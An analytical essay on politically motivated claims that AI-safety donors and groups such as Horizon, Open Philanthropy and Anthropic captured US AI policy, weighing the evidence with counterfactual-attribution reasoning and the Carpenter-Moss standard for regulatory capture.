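# Who Shaped AI Law? Weighing Politically Motivated Claims About the Influence of AI Safety Groups

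## The people, the money and the question of who shaped AI law

Since 2022 governments have adopted their first substantial rules for advanced artificial intelligence: American limits on chip exports, an executive order by President Biden, state laws in California and New York, and the European Union's AI Act. A dispute over who shaped these rules has grown alongside them. Critics in the press, the technology industry and the Trump administration say that a donor-funded network of people worried about AI catastrophe captured the policymaking. Members of that network publish accounts of what they achieved, or deny having any policy aims. Both sides benefit if they are believed, and their statements make up much of the evidence.

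The network at issue is the AI safety community, made up of the researchers, advocates, staff and donors who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Many, though not all, have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a group whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became prominent later, particularly among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe.

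### The organisations and their money

EA has no leader or common budget, so any figure for "EA money" is a figure for particular donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given over $4 billion with its help, to causes ranging from vaccines to housing reform.

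According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). They are not a lobbying budget, and they don't show how much the organisation spends on policy.

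AI's prominence within EA is itself disputed. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, grants that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but says global health has received much more money for many years. Commitments by Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest funder, support his claim more strongly for past years than for now. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, counts $4.5 billion over three years for the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. Only $1 billion of that is for 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety that year.

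The Horizon Institute for Public Service is much smaller and appears in nearly every accusation. It trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave it $2.9 million in seed money, and Good Ventures added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Two of the 2024 grants, $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, came from sponsors of donor-advised funds. The filings don't name the people who give through these funds, so they don't show how much of Horizon's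 money comes from any one donor.

Critics also point to two research organisations. The RAND Corporation is a large, old policy institute that works mostly for the US government. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, a small part of RAND's revenue of several hundred million dollars. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, depended far more on Open Philanthropy, which launched it in 2019 with a $55 million grant. The organisations also have people in common. Jason Matheny founded CSET, later became RAND's chief executive and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot was on the team that launched CSET.

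The super PAC Leading the Future is on the other side, favouring rapid AI development and light regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company financed the group's launch in August 2025 (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). By April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported this figure alongside the official filings.

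Later disclosures show much smaller sums. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports $28.4 million spent by mid-October, a little over $20 million in hand and no new donations in the latest quarter. Hashim openly criticizes the group, but he took the numbers from its filings. Part of the gap may be pledges that never arrived, and part may be money held by affiliates that file under different rules. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. A political committee also has reason to announce the largest total it can defend, because the announcement alone may frighten candidates.

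The safety side also has election money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own family of super PACs, on condition that the money not go to elections. Sledge found that the two rival networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one House candidate in New York, Alex Bores, who lost.

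### How outsiders can pay people who work in government

Horizon's programme is the usual example of private money funding staff in public offices. Zwetsloot described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Pay now ranges from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to an advertisement on a Rutgers University careers site.

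The legal basis depends on where the fellow works. In Congress, the fellow works for a member or committee while the sponsor pays. House and Senate rules generally forbid private subsidies for official work but allow fellowships, on the theory that the fellow is there to learn. Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties should bring the sponsor no benefit beyond the fellow's own education. In the Senate, someone on an outside salary who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree to follow the chamber's code of conduct.

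Federal agencies can also use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 to borrow someone from a university, a state or local government, or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency and the home institution negotiate who pays, and the home institution may pay the whole salary. During the assignment, the borrowed person does government work and is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, while formally remaining an employee of the home institution.

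Published accounts often conflate the two. The Washington Examiner, for instance, cites the Personnel Act as the authority for Horizon's placements in both Congress and the administration. The statute's definition of a federal agency includes some legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' personal offices. The distinction matters for checking claims because a Personnel Act assignment rests on a written agreement that a records request may uncover, whereas Congress has exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act.

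The arrangement is lawful, but people disagree about whether it is proper. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on rules in which their funders have an interest. Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct the work. It told the Chronicle that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. The Washington Examiner counted nine congressional placements with Republicans and six with Democrats, which is consistent with Horizon's account as far as party goes. But Stretton's objection concerns the subject a fellow works on and who pays for the work, which the party count doesn't address. A donor who thinks Congress needs more people who understand AI risk can further that goal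 by funding fellowships, without giving anyone instructions.

### Attribution and counterfactual influence

Attribution means assigning an outcome, or part of it, to the actors who caused it. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a particular actor. Suppose three groups campaign for a bill and it passes. Each group may sincerely tell its donors that it helped pass the law, but the bill might have passed without any of them.

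Suppose the bill had a 60% chance of passing with no campaign and an 80% chance with all three groups at work, so together they added 20 percentage points. If the groups could only help, and the bill passed, the chance that it would have failed without them is 20 out of 80, or one in four. That is a respectable result for an advocacy campaign, but it falls far short of supporting the claim "we passed the law".

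Dividing the 20 points among the groups is harder. If any two of them would have achieved nearly as much as all three, say 78%, then removing one group lowers the figure by only 2 points, and the three separate effects add up to 6. But if the sponsor would have acted only with the support of all three, then removing any one lowers it by the full 20 points, and the separate effects add up to 60. The joint effect is 20 points in both cases. So all three groups can be right that they were indispensable, but adding up their claims would count the same influence three times.

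Claims of influence also need to be specific about the outcome. A group may have supplied the clause that defines which companies the bill covers, or brought the vote forward by a year, without affecting whether the bill passed.

Donors want estimates of this kind to help them decide where the next grant goes, and the sums are rising. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Evaluators would like to tell these donors how much a dollar spent on policy achieves.

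They usually have something weaker. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor adviser's case for supporting the institute, points out that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. This counts careers, but measuring the programme's influence would also require knowing how many of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway, whom the hosts would otherwise have taken on, and what any of the fellows changed once there. Coefficient Giving, the funder, concedes the general difficulty and says that where it cannot easily measure a goal, such as lowering the risk of a catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

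### Why most of the evidence comes from interested parties

Bills and executive orders are drafted in private. A bill carries its sponsor's name but has no public record of who suggested which line. Minutes of the meetings behind an executive order, if any exist, may stay closed for years. The people involved seldom talk. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The lack of a response is not evidence either way.

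The people who do talk generally have a stake. A safety group that reports a success is also raising money, and one that denies any policy aim is also protecting its access to both parties. An industry group that describes a conspiracy of doomsayers is also fighting regulation. These claims are motivated, meaning that the people who make them gain from being believed, whether or not the claims are true. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that after the November 2026 elections, in which most Republicans with support from AI super PACs lost, Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The losses are a matter of record, but the claim that AI policy had much to do with them is the interpretation of a rival network that benefits from it.

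### The accusations, 2023 to 2026

The public argument began in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and agencies. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation soon repeated the story. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the attorney general to ask whether a British institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation and blamed the company for a wave of state bills. In September 2026 the complaint grew into a campaign across the administration, with the Defense Department posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Sacks attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).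 By early November the press was quoting a White House memo that accused the effective altruism movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jab at its work on animal welfare.

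## What a capture claim asserts, step by step

A capture claim states that an outside group took control of a policy process and turned it to its own ends. When critics make that claim about a fellowship programme such as Horizon's, they are making six factual claims at once, and any of them can be true while the next is false:

1. A donor paid for the programme.
2. The programme placed a person in a public office.
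3. The person worked on AI policy there.
4. The work changed a text, such as a bill or a rule.
5. Congress or an agency adopted the text.
6. Without that person, the change would not have become law.

Evidence gets scarcer down the list. Tax filings and grant pages show who paid, and Horizon publishes where its fellows work. But usually only the host office knows what a fellow does all day, and the drafts and emails that could show whose words ended up in a bill are in congressional files that can't be obtained through records requests. The last claim is about something that did not happen, so documents can't settle it, but they can make it more or less plausible. For example, a draft that already contained the same clause before the fellow arrived would count heavily against it.

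A claim about a donor's motive is separate from a claim about the donor's influence, since a donor can want a law without affecting it, or affect one unintentionally. Critics of Horizon attribute two motives to its donors. The first is fear of an AI catastrophe, which the donors openly say is why they want governments to act. The second is profit, through their ties to AI companies that might gain from the rules. Evidence that the donors fear a catastrophe doesn't support the claim that they want to profit.

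### The standard of proof for regulatory capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the special interest, and show that the special interest deliberately pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

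The definition refers to industry, but Carpenter and Moss treat that as shorthand. They note that labour unions could also capture a regulation, and so could activists who value something like safety more than the public does. Donors who worry more about AI catastrophe than most voters do would fit that last description.

This standard is easier to meet than the six-step chain in one way, because it requires only that the influence was an appreciable part of the cause, not that the law would have failed without it. It is harder to meet in another, because it also requires that the change was bad, so a fellow who improved a bill would not count as having captured it.

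Carpenter and Moss argue that evidence of motive cannot replace evidence of action. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, they write, the police would have reason to look at the son but no grounds to convict him. They also criticise capture scholars' long-standing use of an 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way, which shows only what one interested observer expected. They find the evidence of industry action incomplete even for the US airline regulator of the mid-twentieth century, which they consider the nearest thing to a proven case.

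They concede that a standard this high will miss some real capture, so a claim that falls short of it is unproven but may still be true. This is a serious drawback for claims about Congress, where the relevant papers are private.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in a ProMarket essay that researchers could infer it from the statutes Congress has passed, and look for agencies that depart from them. That works for an agency with an old mandate but gives little help with a country's first AI law, which has no earlier statute to depart from. Other scholars use the word "capture" far more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under that definition, almost every successful lobbying campaign is capture, so a critic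 and a defender of Horizon could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call them capture.

Capture claims can also be made about AI companies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They defined capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, then asked which channels of influence companies were using. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Yet most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The experts also gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, so there was no agreed public interest against which to judge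 whether policy had been captured.

In the interviews, one expert said that some government roles have no funding or rely on third parties for it, and Wei and colleagues describe companies paying for such roles. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical staff sometimes made an office less likely to attempt the most extreme regulation. If that is also true of Horizon's fellows, they might make AI bills milder as easily as stricter.

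The study tallies the channels of influence that experts consider important. It doesn't trace any company's words into a law or show that the law would have been different without them, so on those two steps it is no stronger than most accusations against Horizon. The study also has ties to a party in the dispute. Wei was a fellow at RAND, gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, and RAND is a regular target of capture claims about safety donors. The study looked only at companies, so its findings can't clear the donors. It acknowledges that other special interests can influence policy, and cites a paper on the AI safety community as an example.

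### Politico's report on the Horizon fellows

On October 13, 2023, Politico published the article that later critics draw on most, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The headline describes a completed takeover. The article establishes the money and the placements, but its reporting on the later steps is less certain.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, did not dispute the seed grant of nearly $3 million, but said that the organisation took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. It is less clear how much of Horizon's later income came from Open Philanthropy, because Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot did not answer that question. The evidence for the placements is as solid as the evidence for the seed grant. Politico found Horizon fellows with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's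 main partners on AI legislation, and with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI developers. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, three federal departments and several think tanks. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices.

Whether these people worked on AI policy depended on the office. Politico asked the hosts and printed their replies:

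| Host | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|
| Heinrich | The AI fellow gives input under the supervision of senior aides; the senator decides policy |
| Young | The fellow works on biosecurity and has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
| Rounds | No reply |
| House Science Committee | The AI fellow works on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
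| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow, since hired permanently, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

The CHIPS and Science Act is a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and funds research, including some on AI. So two of the six offices confirmed AI work and two described work that was mainly on something else. Photographs also showed the Rounds and Heinrich fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September. The offices had a reason to play down an outsider's role, since senators don't want to look as if a donor's employee writes their bills. But the replies from Young and the Commerce Committee named other specific work, which a reporter could check, so they deserve more weight than a general assurance that the senator makes up his own mind.

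On whether the fellows changed a text, Politico wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". The main support was a page on Open Philanthropy's website, which said that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress. That is decent evidence about the programme, because the funder was describing the work it expected fellows to do. It is likely, then, that some fellows helped to draft something, but neither the page nor the article identifies a specific bill or clause.

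Most of the remaining support consists of critics' fears. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench the biggest companies by pushing for licences. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight spoke of staffers who would "potentially" write new laws. These were reasonable worries in 2023, but like Olney's letter, they are evidence only of what observers expected to happen.

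Politico's strongest evidence on drafting concerned someone outside Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Because this evidence included a specific text and known groups of recipients, the next step would have been to compare Alstott's wording with the framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley released that September, but Politico did not do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, so the senators had more than one possible source for the idea.

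Politico also found a change in how the programme described its recruitment. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term impact of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 the language about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship, and both organisations said they did not screen for beliefs about AI risk. Practice may have changed when Horizon became independent, or only the wording may have. Either way, the 2022 text is better evidence about the first cohort than the later denial, because Open Philanthropy wrote it for applicants before any reporter was asking. An effective altruism job board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic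 risks", but this is much weaker evidence. The board chose that label, which tells us more about who hears of the fellowship than about what Horizon looks for.

The alleged motive is money, and the financial ties were real. Dustin Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said that any return from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, which several experts disputed. If money explained the network's support for licensing, one would expect both companies to favour it. OpenAI's Sam Altman did, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". His statement fits badly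 with the simplest version of the charge, though it doesn't settle the matter, since companies can say one thing in public and another in private. Horizon also says that it takes no corporate money, according to the grants directory fundsforNGOs. If so, that rules out direct payment by an AI company, but not gifts from people who own shares in one.

Some of the critics Politico quoted made a different claim, about what Congress pays attention to, which could be true even if nobody drafted anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress has little attention to spare for technology, so focusing on extinction leaves less time for discrimination or privacy. According to the free-market R Street Institute, advocacy groups that meet lawmakers repeatedly can make one way of framing a problem seem natural and push others aside, especially where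 lawmakers know little to begin with. Politico had one direct piece of evidence for this. After Alstott testified to a Senate panel, Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony had "underscored the fright" he already felt, which suggests that Alstott strengthened Romney's belief but did not create it. A proper test would estimate what Congress would otherwise have discussed, for example by comparing the subjects of its hearings before and after the fellows arrived.

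Venkatasubramanian also compared Open Philanthropy's whole AI network with the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid staff in the White House science office, and that a national AI commission he chaired boasted that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". The two networks' funding and placements look much alike. But the evidence that they affected legislation consists of the commission's boast in Schmidt's case and outsiders' fears in Horizon's, neither of which traces a clause to its author.

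### What became of the licensing plan

Blumenthal hoped that Congress would act quickly, according to a September 2023 news item, *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. Congress did not enact the licensing framework that year or later. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a related bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group that warns of human extinction, welcomed the bill and listed its weaknesses in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The official record, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), shows that the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce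 Committee on the day it was introduced. Despite MIRI's support, the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed no further action by mid-2026.

Federal policy meanwhile went in roughly the opposite direction. According to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of differing state laws, and two House members followed in June 2026 with a draft bill for a national framework. That September, a bipartisan group of representatives was still writing to House leaders to ask for action (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026).

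The capture claim about federal licensing therefore fails at the adoption step. Congress did not pass the policy, so there is no law to which a fellow could have been indispensable. The fellows may still have influenced the 2023 framework or what senators talked about. But the network had people in the offices of Schumer's three partners and of the plan's author and still could not get the policy through Congress, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

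### A fellow in one office and a bill on chips

The Washington Examiner's November 2025 article has a simpler structure. It relies on the order of events: the Horizon fellow joined Senator Jim Banks's office before Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act. The article puts these two facts together under a headline about securing influence and leaves readers to infer that the fellow wrote the bill, which it never states.

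The article does have good evidence that Horizon fellows worked on export controls, because Horizon describes this work in its own profiles. One fellow supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Neither was the fellow in Banks's office. The article also reports that Banks's staff, while hosting its fellow, drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. This shows that the office was working on the subject at the time, but not who in the office drafted the letters.

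The sequence is weak evidence because of how Horizon matches people. Fellows and hosts choose each other, and an office that plans to legislate on chips has good reason to pick someone who understands them. Fellows would therefore tend to work in offices that produce AI bills even if they had no influence on the bills. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by checking whether Banks was already working on chip exports before the fellow came, or whether similar offices without fellows produced fewer such bills.

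Others were also pushing for the act. The Congressional Record (2025) for September 2 shows that Banks offered its text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with Warren as co-sponsor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and the conservative think tank American Compass wrote to senators asking them to keep it in the bill, according to ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Their letter makes it less likely that the fellow was decisive. It does less to weaken a claim about safety advocates in general, since ARI is one of them.

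When the Examiner's article appeared, only the Senate had passed the act, as part of the defence bill, by 77 votes to 20 (*AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, Washington Technology, 2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had urged Republican senators to drop the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. In early December, negotiators left it out of the final text. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that it had lost momentum. The president signed the defence bill on December 18 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). So the GAIN AI Act did not become law either, though Senator Jim Banks (2026) accurately says on his website that it "passed the Senate".

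The bill's defeat led to another influence claim. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, called the outcome a major lobbying win for Nvidia. The same six steps apply to this claim. Nvidia openly opposed the provision and its chief executive was at the Capitol that week, so the evidence of interest and action is much better than any about Banks's fellow. The text also changed in the direction the company wanted. But the White House opposed the provision too, and might have had it removed anyway. The evidence could still meet Carpenter and Moss's looser causal test, which requires only that Nvidia caused an appreciable part of the shift. A claim that the provision would have survived without Nvidia needs more evidence.

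According to a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website in July 2026, three other bills to restrict China's access to chips were headed for the next Senate defence bill, but their fate was undecided. If one of them becomes law, anyone who credits or blames a fellow for it will have to show that the fellow worked on its text.

### From one fellow to a whole programme

A chain of claims can be weak even when each claim looks fairly plausible, because the probabilities multiply. The numbers below are invented. Each is the chance that a step is true for one fellow, given that all the steps above it are true.

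| Step | Probability, given the steps above | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| A donor paid | 0.99 | 99% |
| The programme placed the fellow | 0.95 | 94% |
| The fellow worked on AI policy | 0.7 | 66% |
| The work changed a text | 0.4 | 26% |
| Congress adopted the text | 0.3 | 8% |
| The change would not have become law otherwise | 0.4 | 3% |

With these figures, the chance that a particular fellow changed a law is about 3.2%. If a journalist used the grant record and the staff list to prove the first two steps beyond doubt, the estimate would rise only to 3.4%, because those steps were nearly certain already. The increase would be that small however much of the article those steps took up. An email that showed the fellow's wording in a bill would make the first four steps certain and raise the estimate to 12%.

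The Examiner counted fifteen congressional placements. If fifteen such fellows have independent chances of changing a law, the probability that none of them did is 0.968 multiplied by itself fifteen times, or about 62%. That leaves roughly a 38% chance that at least one did. A critic who says that the programme may well have changed some law, without knowing which, therefore has a respectable case, although one who points to a particular fellow and law is probably wrong. Donors can reason the same way when they fund many fellows in the hope that a few will matter. However, the 38% includes cases where one fellow altered a single clause in one statute, which is far less influence than taking over Washington would require.

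The 38% figure assumes that the fellows' chances are independent, which they are not, because all the fellows work with the same Congress. Suppose the 0.3 for adoption means that Congress has a 30% chance of adopting all the AI texts and a 70% chance of adopting none. Each fellow's chance is still 3.2%, but the chance that at least one of the fifteen changed a law falls to about 24%. The gap is wider for a larger group. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). For 100 fellows with the same invented odds, the independent calculation gives 96%, but with a shared Congress the chance cannot exceed 30%. These odds would not suit all the real fellows, some of whom work at think tanks or on biotechnology.

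Several fellows can also work on the same bill. *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*, from the American Nuclear Society, says that several of the society's fellows contributed to the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law, because legislation can take years to pass. This supports the idea that fellows affect the text of laws. It also complicates the last step of the chain, because if fellows duplicate one another's work, the clause may not depend on any one of them even if it would not exist without the programme.

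For Horizon as a whole, the last step depends on what the offices would have done without it. Some could have turned to TechCongress, another fellowship programme, which had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill by late 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Its next group of 15 advises on subjects including AI and export controls (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Other offices might have had nobody. Irwin (2026), reporting on one congressman's plan to hire an AI specialist, found that no House member yet appeared to employ a staffer who worked only on AI. In an office without one, a single fellow could make a large difference. If a TechCongress fellow would have filled the same post and given the same advice, Horizon's money mainly changed who paid for the work.

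## What accusers gain from the claims, and what they get right

Critics of Horizon could document the money and the placements, but little of what followed. They still gain whenever an audience takes the money and placements as proof of the rest. Companies that build or invest in AI want fewer rules. Politicians want to discredit rules they oppose, journalists want stories that people will read, and campaigners on other AI problems want attention for those problems.

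### Companies and their super PACs

The super PAC Leading the Future has the clearest interest. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose business depends partly on how governments treat AI. In the press release announcing the group, quoted in Fortune (2025), the founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China overtake the United States in AI, and "those who support that agenda".

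The last phrase turns a forecast about a policy into an accusation against people. Whether a particular law would slow American companies enough for China to catch up depends on the law, and economists could study that without knowing who paid for the campaign. The accusation also fits badly with what some safety groups have asked for. On the GAIN AI Act, for example, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a tougher line on China than Nvidia did, backing the bill while Nvidia opposed it.

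### Senator Cruz's foreign-agent letter

Cruz's November 21, 2024 letter about the Centre for the Governance of AI relies on the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to register and disclose what they do.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reprints much of the letter. Cruz noted that the Centre had commented on federal AI proposals, spoken at a closed Senate forum, sent staff to lobby in Washington and arranged a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Most of these activities are easy to check, and lobbying officials about policy is the kind of work the act covers.

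His legal argument has a gap, however. According to the passages he quotes, an agent must register if it works under a foreign principal's direction or is funded largely by that principal. Cruz calls the Centre a principal, yet concludes that it must register. He might have argued that the Centre's American subsidiary, which he calls a shell, was acting for its British parent. Or he might have argued that the British government directed the Centre, but his only evidence for that is joint research and a joint conference, which show only that the two cooperated.

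Cruz had better evidence about influence than about the law. He pointed out that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preventing misuse of powerful models cites the Centre several times. This connects the Centre to a specific text, which Politico never did for a Horizon fellow. The citations show that the drafters used the Centre's work, but not that the guidance would have been different without it. NIST guidance is also voluntary, although Cruz expected companies to treat it as a regulatory framework.

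FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* shows what he stood to gain. He was about to chair the Commerce Committee and, like the incoming administration, he wanted to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Repeal is easier to defend if the policy seems to come from abroad. Much of the letter has little to do with registration. Cruz complains about European censorship of Elon Musk's X and says the Centre seems to focus on left-wing social policy, though the conference he objects to was about severe risks from advanced models. A year later he was trying to stop states from regulating AI, an effort Congress had by then rejected twice, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

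The Centre told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required. Like Cruz, it had an interest in being believed. Cruz had asked the Justice Department to provide its records on the Centre by December 12, and those records would be better evidence than either side's statements.

### The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic

David Sacks made his accusation on October 14, 2025, in reply to Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. Clark had shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible" for the rush of state AI bills,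 as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

The essay supports neither claim well. An executive who sincerely feared AI would publish such an essay, as would a company that wanted to frighten legislators. The word "principally" means that Anthropic influenced the state bills more than anything else did, including the legislators' own views and other groups' lobbying. To support that, Sacks would have needed to show who proposed the bills. He was right that Anthropic had taken a side, since it campaigns for AI rules and months later gave Public First Action $20 million.

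Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and the administration wanted to override state AI laws. If one company had caused those laws, members of Congress would have less reason to treat them as a response to voters. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

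Anthropic's replies were also self-interested. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Chief executive Dario Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vance's position (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A company that needs the government's goodwill has reason to stress agreement. But agreement with the White House on other subjects is not evidence of who was behind the state bills.

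### The campaign of September 2026

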